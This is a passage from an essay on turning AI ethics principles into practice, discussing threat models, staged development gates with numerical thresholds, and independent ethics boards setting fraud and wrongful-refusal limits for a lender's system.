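Galinkin tries to avoid this problem by including harm to users and outsiders in the threat model. But he acknowledges that his framework assumes people can identify the harms and that organisations want to fix them. A team needs some view of what it owes other people to decide what counts as a harm, and ethical principles are meant to express that view. This is a good reason to use principles when choosing what to protect, even though they are a poor guide to how well a defence works.

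Some proposals combine the two approaches. In *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, Catapang (2026) suggests a set of "gates" at each stage of development, from collecting data to monitoring the finished system. A system can't move to the next stage until it meets numerical thresholds for performance and safety, legal and procedural requirements, and limits on carbon emissions and water use. Catapang specifies what would count as success in a trial, but hasn't yet run one.

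Someone still has to set the thresholds. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) propose in *From AI ethics principles to practices* that an independent ethics board, with members from different interested groups, turn principles into criteria for military AI. A similar board for the lender could include self-employed borrowers and set two limits, one on successful fraud and one on wrongful refusals in each group of applicants. The security team would have to meet both, so it couldn't reduce fraud just by turning away more honest applicants.
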